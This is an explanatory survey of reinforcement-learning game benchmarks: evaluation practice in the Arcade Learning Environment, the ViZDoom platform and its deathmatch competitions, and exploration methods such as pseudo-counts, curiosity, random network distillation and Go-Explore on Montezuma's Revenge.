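Sticky actions also test only one kind of robustness. Hausknecht and Stone point out that they don't affect an agent that always presses the same button. An agent that copes with small delays may still fail if the picture or the rules change. The December 2017 ALE release added alternative game modes and difficulty levels, which allow tests of changed rules.

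### Other choices that change a score

Machado and colleagues found that researchers also differed in how they ended episodes, chose settings and reported results, but that they often compared scores across papers anyway.

DQN treats a lost life as the end of a training episode, which changes the Q-learning target. The target for an episode's last step contains only that step's reward, with no estimated future value, so the agent learns that losing a life forfeits everything it could have earned afterwards. This can make it too cautious in a game where a risk is worth losing a life.

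The advice to keep tuning and test games separate also applies to the frame skip. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, evolved agents for six games with four different frame skips. In Seaquest, the agents did best when they skipped 180 frames, or three seconds, between decisions. Agents with the same skip always scored zero in Breakout. A researcher who picks the best skip for each game can therefore raise the scores without improving the algorithm.

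Braylan and colleagues compared the highest scores that any agent had reached in a single episode with DQN's average scores. Such a record is somewhat informative in a deterministic game, because the same agent can normally repeat it, but with sticky actions it would partly reflect luck.

A milder version of this problem affects DQN's 2015 results. Mnih and colleagues evaluated each agent regularly during training, then tested the best version. Machado and colleagues warn that the best score seen during training is biased upwards unless a fresh evaluation follows. If an agent's true average stays at 100 points and its evaluations vary around that with a standard deviation of 20, the highest of ten evaluations will be about 131 on average.

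Reporting only the best version of an agent hides any later decline, even if that version is given a fresh evaluation. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames and 1,189 after 200 million. DQN's average in Breakout fell from 75 at 50 million frames to 35 at 200 million. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average of the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points, with no separate evaluation phase. The results then reflect how well the agent plays while it learns, including any late drop in performance.

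The length of training can also affect which algorithm looks better. After 10 million frames, DQN was ahead of Sarsa(λ) in fewer than 20% of the 60 games, but by 100 million the two were comparable. Most papers used 200 million frames to match DQN's 2015 results. Machado and colleagues kept that total but also reported scores at 10, 50 and 100 million, so that researchers with less computing power could compare results from shorter runs. These totals include skipped frames, so an agent with a frame skip of four makes only 50 million choices in 200 million frames.

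The last of these settings is the list of available actions. Machado and colleagues gave agents all 18, including those with no effect in a given game, so each agent had to learn which ones mattered. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) adopted this rule along with sticky actions, whereas many earlier papers had used a shorter list for each game.

### Practice in 2026

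Recent papers follow these recommendations unevenly. Lintunen and Machado followed nearly all of them with their agent Wayfarer. They trained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives, for 200 million frames and five runs per game, and reported its average performance over the last 10% of training. Machado also led the 2018 paper, so this is not evidence that other researchers have adopted the recommendations.

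*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sticky actions in both training and evaluation, but also adds as many as 30 no-ops and treats a lost life as the end of an episode in part of its training. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) sets the sticky-action probability to 0.25 in some runs and turns sticky actions off in others. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take in both images and text, stops each game after a fixed time instead of at game over. It reports that the wording of the instructions could change a model's strategy and therefore the length of the game.

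*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) adds a search over possible action sequences to PPO. It covers 57 games with sticky actions, but uses three runs of ten million steps, which is at most 40 million frames with the usual frame skip. The results depend on which part of training is reported. Averaged over all of training, one variant beat ordinary PPO in 27 games and lost in 30. Over the final stretch, it won in 34 and lost in 22.

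The software's defaults may explain some of the variation. The latest ALE release dates from August 2026 (*ale-py 0.12.1*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026). The Farama Foundation's documentation lists two standard versions of each game. The first, v5, has a stickiness of 0.25, a frame skip of four and the shorter action list. It originally had a frame skip of five and all 18 actions, as in the experiments of Machado and colleagues, but the maintainers changed both in 2022 to match common practice since DQN. The second, NoFrameskip-v4, has no sticky actions and is the most popular version, according to the documentation.

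Tools that run many games at once also tend to leave sticky actions off. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* lists a default stickiness of zero and up to 30 no-ops for the ALE's own parallel version. EnvPool, a separate tool for the same purpose, also defaults to zero, so *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients* had to turn sticky actions on when using it. Two people can train the same algorithm on Breakout with the same ALE release and get different results because only one of them has sticky actions on. The Farama Foundation advises researchers to keep the stickiness at 0.25 and to report the value they used.

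## From 2016: ViZDoom adds a first-person view and custom tasks

Kempka and colleagues argued that Atari games were a poor test for agents that might one day control robots. The games are two-dimensional, look little like the real world, and show the action from outside, whereas a robot with a camera sees the world from its own position. The best learning agents also already outscored people on average, so researchers needed a harder test.

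Researchers had already built programs to play several first-person shooters, but those programs received information that human players can't normally access, such as the exact positions of walls and enemies. Kempka and colleagues wanted agents to play using only the image on the screen.

### Why Doom

"ViZDoom: A Doom-based AI Research Platform for Visual Reinforcement Learning" compared seven game engines, the software that draws a game's world and applies its rules. Half-Life 2 and Unreal Tournament 2004 had closed source code and no direct access to the screen image. Quake III Arena had no scripting language for writing new tasks. Doom 3 had complicated code and took up 2 gigabytes of disk space, and the newest Unreal Tournament needed a powerful computer. Cube was simple and had a good map editor, but it was last updated in 2005 and few people knew it.

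Doom takes up about 40 megabytes, and its players have spent decades writing maps and tools for it. Its engine was also the only one of the seven that could draw the picture on the main processor. An agent can therefore read the image without copying it from a graphics card, and researchers can run many copies of the game on a server with no display.

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) compared ViZDoom's speed with that of two other platforms released in 2016. At a resolution of 320 by 240 pixels, ViZDoom produced 2,500 frames a second on one processor core. DeepMind Lab, which uses the Quake III engine, produced 100 on a processor and 800 with a graphics card, and Project Malmo, which uses Minecraft, produced 120 with a graphics card. ViZDoom can reach about 7,000 frames a second, but only at a lower resolution. It has the simplest graphics of the major first-person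 platforms, so it is only a modest step towards what a robot's camera would show.

### Control modes and extra information

In ViZDoom's synchronous mode, the game waits for the agent to choose each action, which suits training with slow learning algorithms. In asynchronous mode, the game runs at 35 frames a second without waiting, so a slow agent misses some frames. Both modes have a spectator version in which a person plays and the program records the moves so that an agent can learn from them.

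Synchronous games are deterministic, which helps with debugging, but the Brute exploited the same property in the ALE. Many ViZDoom scenarios place the agent or the monsters at random, so a single memorised sequence of actions won't work in every episode.

Besides the screen image, ViZDoom can provide a depth buffer, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes, the December 2016 version added a top-down map and a labels buffer, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. ViZDoom added sound in 2021.

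The extra buffers can help researchers work out why an agent plays badly. If its score rises sharply when it receives object labels, it was probably having some trouble recognising objects. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, trained agents on one combat map, some with the colour picture alone and others with object labels added. The agents with labels did better on that map and on maps they had never seen.

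Those labels came from the game engine and were perfect, but a robot's would not be, so Huang also trained a network to work out the labels from the picture. On a standard measure of overlap with the true labels, it scored 0.85 on the training map and 0.68 on a complicated new one. An agent that had to produce its own labels may therefore benefit less than one given perfect labels, especially somewhere unfamiliar.

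### Custom tasks and the first experiments

To build a scenario, a researcher draws the map in a visual editor and writes a script that determines what happens in it, what earns a reward and when the episode ends. A settings file sets the remaining options, such as the time limit and which buttons the agent may press.

Researchers can use custom tasks to isolate one skill. To test whether an agent can remember where it has been, they can build a maze without monsters. In the ALE, they would have to look for a game that needs memory, and a low score on it might have some other cause.

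But custom tasks lack the independence that the ALE gained from using commercial games. In ViZDoom, a researcher can adjust the map or the reward until a method succeeds, perhaps without realising how much the adjustments helped. In the first two experiments, the same team designed the platform, the tasks and the agents.

The first task was the shooting scenario from the frame-skip comparison. The agent earned 101 points for killing the monster and lost 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action. The version on the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments* page gives 106 points for the kill and deducts 5 for every shot, so a kill with a single shot also earns 101. It deducts the 1 point for every frame instead of every action. At that rate, the best agents' average of 82.2 means they typically killed the monster in about half a second.

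Agents that chose an action on every frame scored much less consistently, with a standard deviation of 75, compared with 9 for agents with a frame skip of four. They were also more prone to standing idle or walking away from the monster. Agents trained with a frame skip of 40 improved from 56.2 to 68.4 when they could choose on every frame, so coarse control explains only part of their low score.

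Kempka and colleagues considered this task closer to a flat arcade game than to a 3D world, so they also built the maze with the acid floor. The agent earned one point for each frame it survived and lost 100 for dying. Episodes lasted at most 2,100 frames, or one minute. An agent that stood still survived about 11 seconds and scored 284, while the trained agent averaged about 1,300.

During training, the agent also received 100 points for each medical kit and lost 100 for each vial of poison. These are shaping rewards, extra rewards that steer an agent towards behaviour the designer expects to work. The reported scores exclude them, so the 1,300 measures survival. But the agent didn't have to discover for itself that medical kits prolong life, which is arguably the hardest part of the task.

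Results also varied widely around the average. The agent occasionally got perfect scores fairly early in training, but even at the end it seemed to survive no longer than a random player from some starting positions. Its average dropped suddenly three times during training, and the researchers could not explain why.

### The deathmatch competitions of 2016 and 2017

Competitions restored some of the independence, because the organisers designed the test and other teams built the agents. In the Visual Doom AI Competition, agents fought one another in deathmatches, games in which every player tries to kill all the others. An agent's score, counted in "frags", was the number of opponents it killed minus the number of times it killed itself.

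Teams could train their agents in any way, with any of ViZDoom's extra buffers. During the matches, agents received only the screen image and the numbers a player can see on it, such as health and ammunition. The game ran in real time, with each agent on its own computer.

The competition had two tracks. The first used one map that the teams knew in advance, and the only weapon was a rocket launcher. In the second, agents started with pistols on maps they had never seen and had to find better weapons. The organisers made these maps themselves in 2016. In 2017 they chose five at random from 88 that Doom players had published, which further reduced the chance that the test would favour a particular method.

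| Year and track | Winner | Frags | Runner-up | Frags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1 | 559 | Arnold | 413 |
| 2016, unseen maps | IntelAct | 256 | Arnold | 164 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin | 248 | Arnold2 | 245 |
| 2017, unseen maps | Arnold4 | 275 | YanShi | 273 |

The 2016 and 2017 totals are not comparable because the 2017 tracks had ten matches each instead of 12, agents had to wait ten seconds after dying, and the opponents were stronger. The placings of the 2016 winners, which the organisers entered again in 2017, are a better sign of progress. F1 came fifth on the known map, and IntelAct came third on the unseen ones. The gaps between first and second place in 2017 were too small to show which agent was better.

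F1 learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method in which many copies of the agent play at once. Its designers used a curriculum, starting it on a small map with weak opponents and gradually making both harder. A curriculum helps when rewards are rare, because a beginner seldom kills a strong opponent and so has little to learn from.

IntelAct used a method called direct future prediction. For each action, its network predicted how measurements such as health and ammunition would change, and the agent chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the predictions. Suppose a kill has a weight of 1 and a point of health 0.1. An action that should bring one kill and lose 20 points of health is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent would do nothing instead. Lowering the health weight to 0.01 raises the action's value to 0.8. The designers can therefore change the agent's priorities without retraining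 it.

Arnold used one network for moving around and switched to another for fighting when it detected an enemy. Its designers also made it crouch all the time. None of its rivals could aim up or down, so many of their shots missed. Arnold died only five times in two hours on the unseen maps, compared with 83 times for IntelAct. The organisers disabled crouching in 2017 because one hard-coded key press gave such a large advantage.

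Other leading agents also relied on handwritten rules. IntelAct used them to choose weapons, Marvin used a handcrafted aiming policy when its network's confidence was low, and Arnold4 ran straight ahead if it had stood still for about a second. The results therefore reflect what the teams knew about Doom as well as how well their agents learned.

The agents also made mistakes that people seldom make. In 2016 an agent called Ivomi finished the first track with −578 frags because it killed 149 opponents and itself 727 times. A rocket that hits a nearby wall can kill whoever fired it. In 2017 Wydmuch and colleagues measured how often each agent had an opponent in view when it attacked. On the unseen maps, this ranged from 37% to 76%, while they said it is usually close to 100% for people. Certain wall textures made some agents fire wildly at the wall. Many agents also ignored opponents who had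 just left their view, apparently because they had little or no memory.

No agent came close to human ability in 2016. After the 2017 competition, one of the organisers could consistently beat every entrant by a wide margin, though it took some effort. This was an informal test with one player and no published scores, but the result leaves little doubt that people were still ahead.

### The standard scenarios

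ViZDoom comes with the custom tasks that researchers have used most. Because many groups use them, a researcher can compare a new agent with earlier ones on tasks somebody else designed. The main tasks are as follows.

| Scenario | Task | Reward | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Shoot a stationary monster | +106 for the kill, −5 a shot, −1 a frame | Aiming |
| Predict Position | Hit a walking monster with a single rocket | +1 for the kill, −0.0001 a frame | Timing |
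| Defend the Center | Turn on the spot and shoot monsters that approach from all sides | +1 a kill, −1 for dying | Aiming and saving ammunition |
| Take Cover | Dodge fireballs | +1 a frame | Linking missiles to lost health |
| Health Gathering | Find medical kits on an acid floor | +1 a frame, −100 for dying | Learning what prolongs life |
| Deadly Corridor | Reach a vest past six armed monsters | Distance gained or lost, −100 for dying | Fighting and navigating together |
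| My Way Home | Find a vest in a maze of rooms | +1 for the vest, −0.0001 a frame | Navigation and memory |

Two of these scenarios show how much the design matters. In Deadly Corridor, the agent earns reward for getting closer to the vest, so it might run for the vest and ignore the monsters. To prevent this, the designers set the game to its highest difficulty, so that the monsters kill an agent that ignores them. In My Way Home, which researchers later used to study curiosity, the agent starts in a random room but the vest is always in the same one. A high score may therefore mean that the agent has learned this maze, not that it could search a new one.

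Health Gathering in this set gives no reward for picking up medical kits, unlike the training version in the 2016 experiment. An agent has to learn that the kits are useful from surviving longer when it collects them. Comparing scores from agents trained with and without the shaping rewards is therefore not a fair comparison of their learning algorithms.

ViZDoom joined the Farama Foundation in 2022, according to the project's original website. The foundation has kept it working with current versions of Python and with the standard interface that many learning libraries use. Maintenance can also change the tasks, so researchers need to state which version they used. The February 2026 release, for example, gave all the standard scenarios the same resolution and display settings and a new version number. Other groups have built sets of tasks on ViZDoom, such as COOM, HASARD and LevDoom. The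 foundation lists LevDoom on its *Third-party environments* page.

### Training on billions of frames

By 2020, the learning software was often much slower than the game. Training involves running the game, choosing actions with a neural network, and updating the network from the results. In a simple program these steps run one at a time, which leaves much of the computer idle.

*Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) runs the games, chooses actions and trains the network in separate processes that work at the same time. Each process that runs games divides them into two groups. While one group advances, the network chooses actions for the other, so the processor seldom waits. On a computer with 36 processor cores and one graphics card, the system trained on 146,551 ViZDoom frames a second. DeepMind's widely used IMPALA system reached 10,708 on the same machine. At Sample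 Factory's rate, a billion frames take less than two hours, compared with about 11 months at Doom's normal speed.

When the work runs in parallel, the network may have changed by the time it learns from a piece of experience. To limit this problem, Petrenko and colleagues used PPO's cap on how far the policy can move in one update, along with a correction that gives less weight to experience the current policy would be unlikely to produce.

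They then trained agents for deathmatches and for duels, which have only two players. The agents could use every control available to a person, and each trained on 2.5 billion frames. The agents trained in groups of eight, and every so often the system changed the settings of the weaker agents or replaced those agents with copies of the best one. Each group played for a total of about 18 years of game time.

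The best agents won every match against Doom's built-in opponents at the highest difficulty, averaging 80.5 kills to 12.6 in deathmatches. This alone is weak evidence of progress since the competitions, because the leading agents of 2016 also beat the built-in opponents easily.

In a second, more informative experiment, Petrenko and colleagues trained another group of agents by having them duel each other. The best of these played 100 duels against the best agent trained on the built-in opponents, winning 78, losing 3 and drawing 19. The losing agent had learned to beat one kind of opponent, a weakness that didn't show in its perfect record against that opponent.

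The researchers still rated their agents below expert players. One reason they gave is that people can hear an opponent firing or picking up ammunition, while the agents received no sound. ViZDoom began providing sound the following year, and the 2026 release added a version of the basic scenario with an invisible monster that the agent has to find by sound.

### Specialised agents and whole levels in 2026

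Small specialised agents can now play single scenarios well with little training. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) trained a network to imitate about two hours of human play in Defend the Center. It averaged 17.8 kills an episode. Four general language models, given the same scene as a grid of text characters with distances, made a total of 13 kills in 28 episodes.

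The comparison favours the small network because it had trained on the same scenario with the same display settings. The language models had no training on the task, and their instructions listed the actions without stating a goal. They were not the strongest models of 2026. Golchinfar and colleagues partly blame slow responses, but one model averaged 88 decisions an episode at 8.9 seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total. An episode lasts at most one minute of game time, so the game probably waited for the model's answers.

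Wydmuch and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that completing a Doom level is harder than playing a deathmatch, because the agent has to find keys and switches and remember which doors they open. They planned to replace the first track of that year's competition with randomly generated levels of this kind. ViZDoom now includes the original Doom levels, which also address the problem of researchers designing their own tests, since professional designers made them for human players. By default, the agent earns 1 point for reaching the end of a level and nothing for anything else, according to the Farama Foundation's *Playing original Doom levels* page.

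*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tests an agent on a complete level of Freedoom 2, a free replacement for Doom 2's levels and artwork. A small model chose a command every half-second from a text description of the scene. When it seemed unsure or stuck, a larger model that could also see the screen made a plan while the game continued. The agent never reached the exit in 33 games, but it explored more of the map and opened more doors when it committed to the larger model's plans. A fixed rule to explore whenever the agent was stuck had a similar effect, but the agent died more often.

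The larger model's written reasoning helps explain the failures. When Bailo told the model that some doors need keys, it mistook ordinary doors for locked ones. Without that information, it went back to collecting items. The text description indicated that a door was closed but not whether it was locked, so at least some of the difficulty came from the agent's limited information. Bailo used models small enough to run on home computers, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

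## From 2016: Games with rare rewards and the study of exploration

The learning methods described so far depend on the agent finding some reward by accident. A beginner at Pong, for example, wins an occasional point by luck and can learn from it. Some games have sparse rewards, meaning that random play seldom or never finds one, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted the ALE's games by how hard they are to explore. They found seven games with sparse rewards where taking occasional random actions is a poor way to explore: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Later studies adopted the list, and Montezuma's Revenge received the most attention.

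### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an underground maze whose first level has 24 rooms. Joe starts on a platform in the middle of the first room. To reach a key, he has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull that rolls along the floor, and climb a third ladder on the left. The key is worth 100 points, and the player earns none before reaching it. Joe then has to go back and use the key on one of two doors at the top of the room.

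The route to the key takes about 70 choices, according to Lintunen and Machado. An agent that moves at random wastes most of its choices, because it is as likely to go down a ladder as up, and it loses a life if it jumps badly or touches the skull. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand choices and leaves the room once every few million. At 15 choices a second, that is several hours of play to find the key and days to leave the room.

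In the 2016 tests by Bellemare and colleagues, DQN averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames, so it finished nearly every game without the key. The rarity of success only partly explains this low score. Random play over that many frames would reach the key about a hundred times, but DQN's replay store would hold only a few of those successes at a time, so DQN seldom learns from them. Burda and colleagues point out that later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points with no special method of exploration.

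### Pseudo-counts: rewarding rarely seen screens

A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, an extra reward the agent gives itself for novelty or surprise. In a small problem, the agent can count its visits to each situation and add a bonus that shrinks as the count N grows:

bonus = β / √N

The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the fewest observations. The constant β sets how much novelty counts relative to points.

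Simply counting visits fails in Atari games because the same screen seldom appears twice. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) explains that in such large problems the count for most situations is still zero at the end of training. The agent therefore gives every unvisited situation the same bonus, even one that closely resembles something it has seen thousands of times.

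Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image based on the images it has already seen. Their model shrinks the screen to 42 pixels on a side with eight shades of grey, then predicts each pixel from its neighbours. Suppose it gives an image the probability ρ, and then gives it the higher probability ρ′ after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ past sightings of this image among n̂ images in total, the two probabilities would be

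ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count is small when one more sighting changes the model's estimate a lot. Take a total of 10,000 images. For an image the agent has seen once, the probability nearly doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. For an image it has seen 100 times, the probability rises by only 1%, from 0.0100 to 0.0101. The bonus in the experiments was

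bonus = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

This gives about 0.050 for the image seen once, ten times the 0.005 for the image seen 100 times. The small constant prevents division by zero and limits the bonus for a new image to 0.5. For comparison, an agent that clips rewards counts the key as 1.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in Freeway with a scripted player that alternated between waiting and walking up the road, for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and then rose roughly in line with the true number of visits, but stayed well below it. The pseudo-count is therefore better as a measure of relative familiarity than as a literal count.

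They then added the bonus to an improved DQN. After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while the agent without it had visited two rooms. After 100 million frames, half as many as DQN trained on in 2015, the agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points. One of its five runs consistently scored 6,600.

The result also depended on the learning algorithm. The improved DQN learned partly from the actual return that followed each action, so rewards changed its estimates for earlier actions faster than with the usual one-step target. Without this change, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. The same bonus helped much less when Bellemare and colleagues added it to A3C, the policy-gradient method behind the Doom agent F1. The A3C agent with the bonus averaged 143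 points after 200 million frames when losing a life ended the training episode, and 1,127 when it did not. Ending the episode at each death probably discouraged the agent from crossing rooms full of traps.

### Curiosity in a Doom maze

Another approach rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its intrinsic reward is the size of its error. A poor prediction suggests that the agent is somewhere it doesn't yet understand.

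*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) uses leaves moving in a breeze to illustrate the problem with rewarding an agent for errors in predicting every pixel. The position of each leaf is practically unpredictable, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they have no effect on it.

Their solution is to make predictions about a summary of the image that leaves such details out. They train a network, the inverse model, to look at two consecutive observations and work out which action the agent took between them. To do this it converts each observation s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). Training favours information that helps to identify the action, such as the position of a wall the agent is walking towards, and gives the network no reason to keep track of leaves. A second network, the forward model, takes φ(s)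 and the action and predicts the next list. The intrinsic reward is

bonus = (η / 2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the predicted list, φ(s′) is the actual one, and η is a scaling factor. The squared double bars mean that the agent adds up the squared differences between the two lists.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in My Way Home, the ViZDoom scenario in which the agent searches a maze of rooms for a vest. The agent got 1 point for finding the vest and nothing otherwise, with a limit of 2,100 steps. They made the reward sparser by starting the agent further from the vest. They trained every agent with A3C on 20 parallel copies of the game and ran each experiment three times.

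| Setting | Starting point | No curiosity | Predicting pixels | Predicting learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Any of 17 places | Learns slowly | Learns, but less well than with features | Learns fastest |
| Sparse | 270 steps from the vest | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Very sparse | 350 steps from the vest | Fails | Fails | Perfect score in two-thirds of runs |

The distances assume the agent takes the best route. With only three runs per setting, the success rate in the hardest one is very uncertain, but the difference from the other methods is clear. Pathak and colleagues also tried replacing the prediction error with random numbers, and none of those agents found the vest. An agent therefore needs a bonus related to what it has experienced.

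"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested whether unpredictable details, such as moving leaves, would distract a curious agent by covering 40% of the picture with white noise in the sparse-reward setting. The agent that predicted learned features still got a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels did much worse.

Pathak and colleagues also tested whether an agent trained with curiosity learns more than the layout of one maze. They trained another agent on a different map, with different wall textures and no reward except curiosity. When they moved it to My Way Home and added the reward for the vest, it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch, so some of what it had learned about exploring evidently applied to new mazes.

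Curiosity helped less when progress required a long, exact sequence of actions. In the console game Super Mario Bros., an agent rewarded only for curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level, then got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 specific key presses to cross. It kept falling in, so it never reached the far side, where it could have earned a reward.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, proposed a bonus that doesn't require the agent to predict the future. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that receive the same image x. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output f(x) is arbitrary but always the same for a given image. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on images the agent encounters. The intrinsic reward is the predictor's error:

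bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is larger on images unlike those it has trained on, so the error measures novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then tested them on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

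They also separated novelty from the game score, because the two should be treated differently when a game ends. If a player dies attempting a difficult jump towards a secret room, the room is still there to discover in the next game, so an agent should keep counting future novelty after a game over. If it also counted future points after a game over, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The RND agent therefore learns two values, one for points within the current game and one for novelty across games, and adds them together.

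This also allows separate discount factors for novelty and points, which Burda and colleagues set to 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.99 a reward 300 choices away is worth 5% of its full value, and at 0.999 it is worth 74%. Raising the factor for points greatly improved the results, while raising it for novelty as well made them worse.

The agents trained with PPO and sticky actions for 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as many as DQN used and equal to more than a year of continuous play. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. In a separate, longer experiment, one run visited all 24 and completed the level once.

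Even agents trained only on the bonus, without the score, consistently found more than half the rooms. Novelty and progress are closely related in this game because the agent has to pick up keys to see new rooms. The relationship is weaker in other games. RND raised the average score from 0 to 1,859 in Venture and from 105 to 8,666 in Private Eye, where an average human scores 69,571. It found no positive reward in Pitfall! and made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris.

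The first level also has a problem that RND seldom solved. It has six doors and four keys, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys by passing doors it could open for an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps with short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that span much of the game.

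*Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) adapted RND to A3C as a comparison for its own new method, and reports that RND failed to reach the vest in both the sparse and very sparse versions of My Way Home. This is only modest evidence against RND, because researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the more general criticism that the RND bonus is hard to interpret. Unlike a pseudo-count, which estimates a number of visits, the bonus is a distance between two networks' outputs, and how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the predictor happens to learn.

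### Attraction to noise and danger

The leaves are an example of the noisy-television problem. If prediction errors earn reward, an agent can collect reward indefinitely by watching static on a television, because it will never learn to predict the next image, and so it has no reason to explore anything else.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained an agent identical to the RND agent except that its bonus came from its error in predicting the next observation. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. With sticky actions, an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it across, so the prediction error never disappears. This agent averaged 400 points, far fewer than PPO with no bonus.

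The random delays added to stop memorisation had therefore become a source of noise that an agent could exploit. The learned features of Pathak and colleagues might not have prevented this, because they leave out events the agent can't influence, and the agent's own actions move it between rooms. RND avoids the problem because its predictor's task has a fixed answer for every image.

Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, a behavior Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive, and were therefore rare in the agent's experience.

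This is harmless in a game, but it follows directly from the method. A novelty bonus rewards anything new, whether it is useful or is new because most agents that try it die. When the game's own rewards run out, the bonus determines what the agent does.

### Go-Explore: returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) argued that intrinsic rewards have two deeper problems. The first is detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. The path to the unexplored half of the western maze is now familiar and earns no bonus, so the agent may never finish exploring that maze.

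The second problem is derailment. An agent must return to a distant point before it can explore beyond it, but the random actions that help it explore also make it less likely to get there. If the route requires 200 correct choices and the agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful random move at each one, it will arrive only about 13% of the time.

Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. To keep the archive manageable, it shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats screens that look the same at this size as one cell. It then repeats four steps:

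1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that cell by restoring a saved copy of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that movements last long enough to get somewhere.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old cell if the new route has a higher score or is shorter with the same score.

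This search doesn't use a neural network. In Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 searches completed the first level within 1.2 billion frames each. But each search produces a fixed list of button presses, which has the same weakness as the sequences the Brute memorised.

A second phase turns these lists into an agent that reacts to the screen. Training begins near the end of a successful route. Each time the agent scores as well as the original route from its starting point, that point moves back a little, until the agent can play from the beginning. The agent learns with PPO in a game with sticky actions and random waits, so it has to cope with variation. It uses the routes as other agents use human demonstrations.

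The resulting agents averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert and about 11,500 for the best earlier agents with intrinsic rewards. The second phase took an average of 4.35 billion frames. Each agent also learned from the routes of ten successful searches, which together took 12 billion frames. Much of the improvement over RND therefore came with far more frames.

When Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by Joe's position, room, level and keys instead of the shrunken screen, the average score rose to 666,474. With the time limit removed, the best single game reached 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. These agents had practised only the first three levels, but later levels are nearly identical to the third.

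Pitfall! was harder, with only 32 positive rewards across 255 rooms. Many actions lose a few points, so ordinary agents learn to stand still. When Go-Explore used shrunken screen images to tell places apart, it found 22 rooms and no reward, probably because many different places in the game look almost the same. When it used the room number and the agent's position instead, the final agents averaged 59,494 points.

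The search also found a bug. A particular series of actions in the last room of a level lets Joe stay there indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 searches that completed the level, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug, so better exploration also made the agent better at finding points that the game's designers never meant to offer. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second phase.

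### The objection to saved states

After Ecoffet and colleagues first announced Go-Explore, other researchers questioned whether it was fair to restore saved games. Go-Explore searched a perfectly repeatable game and could jump to any point it had saved, which a robot in a real building can't do. Most competing agents had to play from the beginning every time and cope with random variation throughout training.

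Ecoffet and colleagues replied that many robots already train in simulators, which can usually save and restore their state. If only the final agent must handle variation, they saw no reason to forbid a repeatable simulator during training. They proposed separate tests for problems where variation matters only in the final evaluation and problems where it also matters during training, and they limited their claims to the first kind.

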